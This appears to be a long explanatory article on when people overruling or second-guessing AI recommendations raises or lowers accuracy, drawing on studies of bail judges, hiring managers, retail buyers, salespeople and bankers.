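How much a seller should adjust depends on p, and surveys of investors and consumers give only a rough idea of it. Most ask whether people use AI for money questions at all, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. The Daily Upside's *Roughly 1 in 5 Financial Advice Seekers Are Turning to AI* reports that 18% of U.S. adults who sought financial advice in the past year used AI tools. In a JD Power survey of 4,000 people, 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months, according to WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*

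The closest figure to p comes from an HSBC survey reported in InvestmentNews' *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust*. Nearly a quarter of respondents who used AI said they used it as a second opinion before making decisions. Some of those decisions probably involved no human adviser, and the figure leaves out people who don't use AI, so the share who check a professional's advice may well be lower. If p were a quarter, the seller in the example would say 123.1 instead of 120, a small adjustment. But p seems to be rising. Wealth Professional's *Two thirds of AI users already take money advice from chatbots* cites a CNBC report that more clients now test their advisers' advice against tools like ChatGPT.

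The example may also exaggerate how much people trust AI. *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (The Commercial Record, 2026) reports a spring 2026 poll of 5,075 U.S. adults. About three in ten had at least some confidence in AI's expertise at managing money, while about eight in ten had at least some confidence in financial advisers. The effect is weaker if we reverse the example's two trust values, so that the buyer trusts the seller twice as much as her own estimate and the AI only as much as her own estimate. If half of buyers then ask the AI, the seller says 113.6, the buyers who ask end at 96.8, and the others end at 102.4.

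For the purchasing manager, p may be close to 1, because her firm's AI gives her a recommendation whether she asks or not. Salespeople who know that the firm uses such a system can plan for it. Investors may also reveal that they have checked, by mentioning the chatbot's answer when they meet their adviser. A McKinsey report co-author told Fortune (2026) that many investors consult AI tools before these meetings.

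### How advisers react to being checked

Advisers may also make less effort for clients who consult an AI. Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira ran four experiments in which participants imagined that a client they had advised also consulted either an AI or another human. As Setionago (2026) describes in *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*, each experiment had roughly 180 to 300 participants, and those in the first had experience of advising. Participants were less motivated to work with clients who had consulted an AI than with clients who had consulted another person, and considered them less competent and less warm.

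In one scenario, a travel agent spent an hour helping a client plan a trip, which the client then booked elsewhere. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client's next trip if the rival had been an AI agent, according to Monash University's *Revealed*. The travel agent lost the booking either way, so the lost sale can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to advisers considering AI far inferior to themselves and feeling insulted by the comparison. The reaction persisted even when clients used AI only for background information.

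The clients were imagined, and participants reported how willing they would be to help but did not have to do any work. A salesperson on commission would lose money by neglecting a buyer who might still place an order, so he may hide his annoyance and keep helping. Spassova expects the effect to be weaker when adviser and client have a long history.

She advises clients not to tell their advisers that they consulted an AI. Earlier research on human advisers suggests that clients should tell them. *Consulting multiple advisors* (2024) found in three studies that telling an adviser about a second adviser at the outset completely removed the first adviser's bad feeling, because they no longer took the consultation as a rejection of their advice. Telling advisers about an AI may not have the same effect if they object to being compared with one at all.

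In Liu and Sinchaisri's basic model, the manager has a different reason to stay quiet, because a seller who knows the manager has consulted the AI can offset its advice exactly. But secrecy also has a disadvantage if the AI can test specific claims, such as how much electricity the machine uses. A salesperson who knows the manager will check those claims has a reason not to make false ones.

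## When does overruling an AI raise accuracy?

Letting a person overrule an AI raises accuracy only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that she could wrongly change. In experiments where the AI was more accurate than the people, letting people make the final decision usually led to worse decisions than the AI alone would have made. People have the best chance of improving on the AI's decisions when they know something relevant that it does not.

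### Mistakes fixed and mistakes added

Suppose an AI chooses between two options, such as buying a machine or not, and is right with probability q. A reviewer overrules a share a of its wrong recommendations and a share b of its right ones. With only two options, every override either fixes a mistake or adds one. So, as with the second opinions on film reviews,

change in accuracy = (1 − q) × a − q × b

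and review helps only if

a / b > q / (1 − q)

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 850 are right and 150 are wrong, and a reviewer overrules 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. She fixes 60 mistakes but introduces 85, so accuracy falls from 85% to 82.5%. She is four times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one, but she would have to be 5.7 times as likely to break even, because the AI is right 5.7 times as often as it is wrong.

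The table shows the same reviewer working with better and worse AIs.

| AI's accuracy | Ratio of a to b needed | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes added | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 120 | 70 | 75% |
| 80% | 4 | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 60 | 85 | 82.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 95 | 87.5% |

If a firm replaced an AI that is 85% accurate with one that is 95% accurate, and its reviewer kept the same habits of overruling it, the firm's accuracy would rise by five percentage points instead of ten. But her habits might change, since people may overrule an AI less once they see it improve.

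The number of overrides is a poor guide to whether they help. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. If she overrules exactly the wrong recommendations, she is always right. If she overrules only right ones, her accuracy is 33%. When a reviewer's overrides lower accuracy, skipping some of them at random would reduce her correct and mistaken overrides by the same proportion. The loss would shrink, but to turn it into a gain she has to get better at choosing which recommendations to overrule.

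The condition changes if some mistakes cost more than others. It becomes

a / b > q / (1 − q) × (cost of a mistake she adds / cost of a mistake she could fix)

Suppose that missing a good machine costs the firm twice as much as buying a bad one, and that the AI is right in 85% of the cases where it recommends against buying. The ratio needed for overruling those recommendations then falls from 5.7 to 2.8, so the reviewer with a ratio of 4 saves the firm money even though she makes more mistakes than she fixes. If the AI is equally accurate when it recommends buying, the ratio needed there rises to 11.3, because wrongly overruling it means missing a good machine, which is the more expensive mistake. A firm should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of recommendation. When there are more than two options, a should count only the overrides that lead to the right answer, because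 a reviewer can replace one wrong choice with another.

### What people do when they disagree with an AI

*Beyond AI advice*, by Berger and colleagues, has the figures needed to check whether real people meet this condition. Its ten datasets contain over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. When their own answer conflicted with the AI's, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time.

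Those percentages are not yet a and b, because they leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The AI was right in 77% of all cases. In 21% of all cases it was right and the person disagreed, and in 13% it was wrong and the person disagreed. If people never overruled an AI they agreed with, then

a = 0.13 × 0.80 / 0.23 = 0.45

b = 0.21 × 0.66 / 0.77 = 0.18

People were 2.5 times as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, but if an AI is 77% accurate, overruling it raises accuracy only when that ratio is above about 3.3. In 1,000 cases, people would fix 104 of the AI's mistakes and add about 139, lowering accuracy to about 73.5%. The advice still helped them, since the same figures imply that they would have been right only 69% of the time on their own. These are averages over very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people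 with advice were more accurate than the AI.

#### A second person who has not seen the advice

Berger and colleagues propose a different procedure. One person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice judges the case and breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing people who had judged the same cases without advice. The procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 4.45.

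The tie-breakers were worse at stopping the AI's mistakes, rejecting its wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. But they sided with it 71% of the time when it was right, compared with 34%, and disagreements in which the AI was right were more common. The tie-breakers seem to have been only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Berger and colleagues measure that ability by comparing, on a bell curve, how often people side with the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. The average rates give about 0.43 for people with advice and 0.48 for tie-breakers, where 0 means no ability. The main difference between the two groups is that tie-breakers have no earlier answer to give up.

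This procedure overrules the AI only when two people independently disagree with it. If each person is right with probability h, and their mistakes are independent of each other's and the AI's, then a is h² and b is (1 − h)². Two people who are each right 69% of the time would then have a ratio of a to b of about 5, well above the 3.3 they need. The actual averages give only 3.4, partly because people do worse on the cases that the AI gets wrong. That ratio implies that the procedure roughly matches the AI's accuracy, but the averages understate the measured gain by about a point, so the procedure may slightly exceed it.

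The procedure also takes more labor, since the simulations needed a second person in 20 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. That person has to be competent, too. When people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, they were right only 51% of the time, and the procedure was less accurate than some versions of AI advice that came with explanations or a statement of the AI's accuracy.

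### Better than people alone, worse than the AI

Earlier experiments show the same ranking. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

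The effect of combining people with an AI depended on which was better at the task alone. The combination did worse than the AI when the AI was better (effect size −0.54), but beat both when the people were better (0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which an AI had 73% accuracy on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To beat the AI's accuracy on either task, people had to correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they replaced its right answers with wrong ones. Reaching 90% on the birds meant correcting at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's explanations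 or its confidence made no significant difference.

Those experiments mostly used older and narrower systems than today's chatbots. The condition implies that review becomes less useful as AI improves, and newer work fits this. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 315 online workers who answered questions on maths, physics and morals, saw an AI's response and then gave a final answer. Workers with OpenAI's GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the figures were 79.5% and 78.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The workers treated the two models similarly, but for overruling to raise accuracy, the ratio had to exceed 7.6 with GPT-4o and only 3.7 with Llama. Both models are old, and a current one would probably require a higher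 ratio.

Giving reviewers more help from the AI may also make them catch fewer of its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was unsafe or its statements deceptive. They deliberately chose questions that AI often gets wrong. Some raters worked without help, some saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, and some worked through smaller questions that Google's Gemini had prepared and mostly answered. The table counts the majority answer of three raters as an override whenever it was right and the model's own answer was wrong, or the reverse.

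| Raters | AI's accuracy alone | a | b | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 65.3% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 65.3% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 63.4% | 0.36 | 0.22 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 63.4% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

With either kind of help, raters fixed a smaller share of the AI's mistakes. Gemini's help still raised the ratio above the threshold, because raters changed only half as many right answers to wrong ones as before. Accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with Gemini alone. Shi and colleagues caution that something other than the help may have caused the differences between the groups.

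On 12.7% of all the questions, Sonnet was wrong and raters without help were right, so a perfect judge of whom to believe would have reached 78% accuracy. Nobody has found a good way to make that judgment. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing between the two answers, most of them based on how confident each side was, and on average these did no better than the more accurate side alone. Similar rules gained 0.4 points over the AI in an earlier study with a different model, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which is too little to distinguish from chance. The raters in that earlier study were members of the public, and experts might have added more.

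### Facts the AI does not have

The ratio of a to b also measures how strongly an override indicates that the AI is wrong, which is why private information matters so much. If the purchasing manager overrules the AI only when she knows a particular fact, the ratio is how many times as common that fact is among the AI's wrong recommendations as among its right ones.

Suppose the AI recommends against 1,000 machines and is right about 850 of them. The manager sometimes knows of a large order, missing from the AI's data, that a machine would help to fill. Such an order exists in 40% of the cases where the AI is wrong and in 5% of the cases where it is right, where the machine is a bad buy despite the order. If she overrules the AI in all of these cases and no others, her ratio is 40% divided by 5%, or 8. She fixes 60 mistakes and adds about 43, so accuracy rises to nearly 87%. With an AI that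 is right 95% of the time, the same rule would fix 20 mistakes and add about 48, so accuracy would fall. Overruling a very accurate AI therefore raises accuracy only if what she knows is nearly conclusive.

If a manager has only the data the AI has, overruling it can raise accuracy only where the AI uses those data badly. But she may have information the AI lacks, and *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that experts can add such information even when they predict worse than an algorithm overall. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) suggests, for example, that a doctor may read X-rays less accurately than an AI but notice something about the patient that no X-ray shows.

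Reviewers can misjudge how much their own information adds to the AI's advice. Suppose the manager and the AI both used the same favourable reliability report, and the manager also has private doubts about the manufacturer. If the AI recommends buying, she may treat this as independent support and count the report twice, so that it outweighs her doubts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting shared evidence twice can make an informative AI harmful to the person it advises. Someone who combined all the evidence correctly would never do worse with the AI than without it, or worse than the AI alone.

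The later model by Kong and colleagues shows that this habit can make a reviewer do more harm than good even when the AI is only somewhat more accurate than she is. For example, a person might be right 76% of the time alone, already have half of the AI's evidence, and treat all of it as new. In the model, the AI does better without her once its own accuracy passes about 82%. In the study's data, though, the workers shared little evidence with the AIs. Their larger problem was that they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

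People also often don't know what information an AI uses, according to *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022). If the firm's AI already uses data from the order book, the large order is no reason to overrule it. A salesperson may give the manager information that the AI lacks, or may only convince her that he has done so.

#### Doctors who saw the results

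Reviewers may fail to use the evidence they have that the AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

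In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 out of 100 for both groups, but the physicians rated it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, when the correct rating was 0 for both.

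Following the labels probably made the error harder to discover. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recover without the drug. Similarly, a manager who never buys a machine the AI recommends against never finds out which of those machines would have been worth buying.

The physicians had some reason to trust the AI at the start. They knew nothing about the disease, and no one had told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible under those conditions, and that doctors in practice have patient histories and other information. But these physicians also got clearer and faster feedback than the purchasing manager and most other reviewers get.

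## What happened when people overruled algorithms at work?

Field studies of bail, hiring and retail found that overruling an algorithm led to worse results on average. But about one in ten bail judges in an American city did better than the algorithm they overruled, and a retailer's buyers did worse than the retailer's algorithm only on products that were no longer new. Results are more mixed in banking and business sales, where the person who makes the final decision deals directly with customers.

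### Results that nobody sees

A firm can tell whether an override was right only if it knows what would have happened without it, but its records usually show only the result of the option chosen. American bail judges, for example, decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Defendants who go home may miss a court date or get arrested again. If an algorithm recommends release and the judge orders jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have done either.

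Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge jails 20 of them and releases the other 80, eight of whom (10%) get into trouble. The court's records don't show how many of the 20 jailed defendants would have got into trouble if released. If all of them would have, the algorithm's rate would have been 28%, and the judge did much better. If none of them would have, the algorithm's rate would have been 8%, and the judge jailed 20 people for nothing.

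The purchasing manager's firm has the same gap in its records. So does a bank, which never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for things such as age and earlier convictions, then converted the total to a risk score from 1 to 6. It recommended jail for about 16% of defendants, but 54% of those were released anyway. Of the defendants it recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail, some because they didn't pay the bail the judge set. More than half of all overrides therefore kept someone in jail, and we can't observe what those defendants would have done if released.

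The court's way of assigning cases helped the researchers fill this gap. Cases went to whichever judge was on shift, so judges working similar shifts saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a certain risk score, and their cases show how often such defendants commit misconduct when almost none are in jail. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a 100% release rate. They repeated this for different risk scores to estimate how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed at any given release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge didn't look bad merely for being lenient.

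Using this method, the researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without it, the share could have been anything from 0 to 98%, depending on assumptions about the jailed defendants. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers also estimate, though with a wide margin of error, that 69% of judges did worse than someone releasing the same number of defendants at random.

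Of the 83% of defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed a court date or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been lower, at 14.7%, even if the judges had released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have done either, so the judges may have jailed people who were safer than the ones they released. The 9% is a rough figure, though, and the two groups could have been equally risky.

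The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. These checks mattered because judges might have been pursuing other aims, such as preventing violence even if more people missed court dates. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally than it did.

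#### What the better judges did differently

The researchers split the judges into those who had very probably done worse than the algorithm and the rest. The weaker group raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 points, while the stronger group lowered it by 1.5. Luck doesn't explain the difference, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The stronger judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and they were no more experienced. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, and no other background clearly mattered.

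Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's decisions from the information the algorithm used, to see what separated the groups. The two models performed almost equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they made good use of private information. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so whatever they added to the recorded facts made their decisions worse.

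The judges got much of their extra information from a written report with details of the charges, the defendant's address and warnings from court staff. They usually decided from this report before hearing from a defence lawyer, so few of these overrides can have resulted from a persuasive pitch. The weaker judges were harsher than the stronger ones on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more lenient towards defendants whom court staff had flagged as a possible danger, even though those flags did predict trouble. When the researchers asked what mattered in setting cash bail, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones on mental health, drug use and money.

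The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After hearing the case of someone who had been out on bail and now faced a charge such as murder or rape, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants they saw over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed. A salesperson who tells the purchasing manager about a rival's machine that caught fire may be counting on a similar reaction.

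### Hiring managers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The median worker stayed only 99 days, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The test seems to have been useful, because new hires stayed about 25% longer after a workplace introduced it.

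The researchers counted one exception for each applicant a manager passed over to hire someone with a lower rating. Suppose three green applicants, two yellow and one red compete for a single job. A manager who hires a yellow applicant makes three exceptions, one for each green applicant passed over. Hiring the red applicant would have made five, the most possible, so the manager's exception rate is 3/5, or 0.6. The average rate in the study was 0.22.

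Managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test hired people who left sooner. Among 445 managers who made about 91,000 hires, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. Workplaces where managers made more exceptions also gained less from introducing the test. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

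Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired at the same place a month or more later, so their time in the job can be compared with that of the people hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds was stronger. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows about 12% longer. Applicants who are still available a month later may be unusual, although the researchers found no link between how long applicants waited and how good they were as workers.

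A bigger weakness is that the data record who started work but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager then hires a yellow applicant, the hire is counted as an exception even though the manager never chose to make one. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the pattern remained. They also checked whether managers were choosing faster workers who would leave sooner. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

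### A retailer that ignored some overrides

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes an experiment by Kushwaha and Kesavan at a retailer whose buyers often vetoed an AI's recommendations. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, so it could see the results of both options.

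Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable, but the algorithm's advantage came entirely from products whose sales had levelled off or were declining. It had no advantage on products new to the market. An algorithm has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a buyer's knowledge is worth more. By the same reasoning, the purchasing manager has a better case for overruling her firm's AI on a type of machine the firm has never bought than on one it has bought 50 times.

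This is the most direct test of overrides, because the retailer could observe what happened when it ignored them. A court deciding on a single defendant can't do that, and neither can a firm buying one machine.

### Salespeople and a model of their own prices

The bail judges usually decided before anyone argued a case to them, but the hiring managers relied partly on interviews with applicants, who had a stake in the decision. Similarly, business salespeople often set prices while talking to the client. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer worked with an American metals retailer that has no price list. Its 17 salespeople priced each order themselves, sometimes after a phone call in which they judged how much the client would pay.

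The researchers built a separate pricing model for each salesperson from about 140,000 earlier pricing decisions. Each model consistently applied that salesperson's own habits, such as giving discounts on large orders. It used no information that the salesperson lacked and was not designed to find the most profitable price.

For eight working days, salespeople entered a price for each order as usual and then received an email. For about 60% of orders, chosen at random, the email showed the price that the salesperson's own model would have set. For the others, it showed only the price they had just entered. The salespeople could then change the price or leave it. Profit averaged $105.11 per item on orders with a recommendation and $94.16 on the rest. The gain came from clients accepting 50% of the quotes, compared with 43%.

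Salespeople moved their price towards the model's on only 19% of the items where they could see the model's price, compared with 14% where they couldn't. Several said the tool might help their colleagues but that their own clients were different.

The recommendations probably don't account for the whole gain. Clients also accepted more of the prices that salespeople had left unchanged, 52% in the group with recommendations and 45% in the other, and better prices can't directly explain that difference. The salespeople chose which prices to change, so the two sets of unchanged prices may not be comparable. Some of the difference may also be due to chance.

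#### When a salesperson knows better

Salespeople in the pricing experiment may also have had useful information that the model lacked. Psychologists call an override based on such information a "broken-leg" case, after an example by Paul Meehl. A model may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. In the experiment, salespeople sometimes saw the model's price and moved theirs further away from it. Clients accepted 56% of those prices, compared with 34% when salespeople made similar changes without seeing a recommendation. This fits the idea that people openly defy a recommendation only when they have a good reason. However, there were only about 100 such cases, and clients who accept a price aren't necessarily profitable.

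Other changes look more like mood or habit. After a day on which clients had accepted many quotes, salespeople charged less and gave less attention to the model. Seeing the model's price cancelled most of this tendency to cut prices. Clients also paid slightly less when they dealt with their regular salesperson, which might be a sign of the clients' influence, but the effect was less than half a percentage point on a typical profit margin of 41%.

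A client sees only one price, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted another. To compare full automation with human pricing, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer estimated how clients respond to prices and simulated the orders. Using the models' prices for every order would have raised expected profit by 4.9%. Letting another algorithm choose between the salesperson and the model for each order would have raised it by 7.8%. The salespeople did better on complicated orders and, according to Columbia Business School, on orders from new customers, while the models did better on ordinary orders from repeat customers. These gains depend on the estimates of client responses, so they are less certain than the experiment's results.

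### Bankers with the final say

In lending, a simple way around the missing outcomes is to ask people to judge old loans whose results are already known. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) did this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, at a large German savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. They trained an AI on more than a million past loans, and it predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's estimate of the risk, and made a final recommendation to invest or not. The bankers earned ten euros if a randomly chosen recommendation proved right, which aligned their interests with the customers' much better than a sales commission would.

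About 30% of the bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's. Their accuracy was three percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. The study found no clear harm from giving bankers the final say, but it included too few bankers to rule out a loss in accuracy of up to about eight points.

Although accuracy was similar, the bankers changed many of the AI's recommendations. The averages imply that, across 270 recommendations, they fixed roughly 36 of the AI's mistakes and added about 45. If the AI was right on 70% of these loans, as it was on the ten that customers later saw, disagreeing at random would have fixed about 24 mistakes and added 57. The bankers were better than chance at choosing when to disagree, but they still added slightly more mistakes than they fixed, so accuracy did not rise.

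All of these loans had been funded, so the study can't show how well bankers would have judged applicants whom lenders had turned away. A loan officer's discretion often matters with those applicants.

#### Why customers followed the banker

The bank then offered the advice to its customers. For each of ten loans, 130 customers received 100 euros each, decided whether to invest it, saw advice, and decided again. One group was told that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. On the four loans where both groups got identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 68% of the time when it came from the AI and 79% when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, the researchers estimate a difference of 15.5 percentage points. The advice was right on seven of the ten loans, and customers who were told that a banker was involved also earned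 more.

The effect was about 21 points for riskier loans and nine points for safer ones, though the effect for safer loans could be due to chance. The margins of error are wide enough that the effect might be the same size for both.

One explanation is that customers expected better advice from a banker and an AI together than from an AI alone. Yang and colleagues doubt this, partly because a third group, who got the joint advice but were told only that it came from a banker, followed it at least as closely as customers who were told about both. If customers had valued the combination, mentioning the AI should have made them follow the advice more closely.

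To test whether customers followed bankers because they believed bankers were more accurate than AI, the researchers ran an online experiment in which everyone got the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. The 87 participants included in the analysis had expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time and an AI about 70% of the time. They still followed the advice about seven percentage points more often when a banker was involved, and their expectations about accuracy didn't explain the difference.

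Yang and colleagues suggest that a human presence is reassuring. People who felt unsure of their own decisions reported feeling more comfortable relying on the adviser when a banker was involved, and those who felt more comfortable followed the advice more. But comfort accounts for only a small part of the effect, which fell from 7.1 to 5.9 points once the researchers included it in the analysis. The study also can't conclusively rule out that people thought the advice was better when a banker was involved, because the questions about trust in the adviser's competence formed an unreliable scale, and the researchers had to drop one of them.

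If buyers react like these customers, they will give more weight to an AI recommendation with a human's name on it, even when the human has added nothing. That could help a firm whose managers ignore good advice. A seller could also use it by telling buyers that one of its engineers has checked a flattering estimate from the seller's own AI.

### Private information, habit or incentive?

| Who had the final say | Sign of private information | Sign of habit or incentive | What the records leave open |
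|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | The stronger judges outperformed a model of their own decisions | The weaker judges became stricter after an unrelated violent case | Which private facts helped the stronger judges most |
| Hiring managers | None on average | Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner | Whether managers had favourites or misjudged applicants |
| Retail buyers | The algorithm had no advantage on new products | Overrides lowered profits on older products | Why buyers overruled good recommendations |
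| Salespeople | Clients often accepted prices that defied the model | Prices fell after a good day | Whether the defiant prices were more profitable |
| Bankers | They disagreed with the AI more wisely than chance | None measured | Whether they would do as well while earning commission |

Hoffman and colleagues explain why hiring records can't be used to tell bias from error. A manager who prefers applicants who share their hobbies will hire the same people as one who wrongly thinks those hobbies predict good work. The difference matters to a firm because better information might correct the second manager but not the first.

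How often people overrule an algorithm doesn't reliably show their motive either. Hiring managers who made more exceptions did worse, but the bail judges who outperformed the algorithm overruled it as often as the other judges did. A firm that looked only at how often people disagreed with its AI could restrict the people whose judgement it needs.

The effect of incentives is easier to detect when they change while the algorithm stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges presumably did not gain and then lose information about defendants within a few weeks, so it seems more likely that they wanted to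 avoid blame.

Blame may also explain why people follow an algorithm when it recommends leniency. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%. One possible explanation is that judges face less criticism for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

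The purchasing manager may feel a similar pressure to accept the AI's "do not buy". Her firm will have a record of her override if she buys the machine and it breaks down, but probably no one will ever know if she misses a good one. A salesperson therefore has to overcome her fear of blame as well as her doubts about the machine.

All the algorithms in these studies are simple compared with current AI. A better algorithm would probably have made the overrides look worse. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more sophisticated model using the same data, the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%. The judges also had some information that the algorithm lacked only because it used a fixed list of facts. A current AI could read the descriptions of the charges and the warnings from court staff.

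The algorithm would still miss what people say to each other outside the system. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer give the example of a salesperson who learns on the phone that a client needs the metal urgently and would pay more for it. They warn that the salesperson may give this information too much weight because it is fresh and vivid. The client also has a reason to hide the urgency, and a salesperson visiting the purchasing manager has a reason to claim urgency that doesn't exist.

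## Does hearing an advocate add facts or only pressure?

A pitch can add both facts and pressure, and the person hearing it often can't tell which changed her mind. The pitch makes her decisions more accurate only if it sways her far more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. That is more likely when the advocate knows things the AI doesn't, when she can check what the advocate says, and when she also hears from someone with the opposite interest. This conclusion rests mostly on theory and arithmetic, because the closest experiments involve defence lawyers and AI explanations, not salespeople arguing against an AI.

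### What a pitch does to accuracy

A pitch against the AI can lead a reviewer to overrule more of its wrong recommendations, but also more of its right ones. If the AI is right with probability q, and the pitch raises the share of wrong recommendations she overrules by u and the share of right ones by v, then

change in accuracy = (1 − q) × u − q × v

Consider again the reviewer who overrules 40% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, working with an AI that is right 85% of the time. Without a pitch, her accuracy is 82.5%. Now suppose a salesperson argues against every recommendation and is equally persuasive whether or not he has a good case. Then u and v are the same number, d, and

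change in accuracy = d × (1 − 2q)

This lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If d is 0.10, accuracy falls by seven points to 75.5%. A salesperson who is twice as persuasive lowers accuracy by twice as much.

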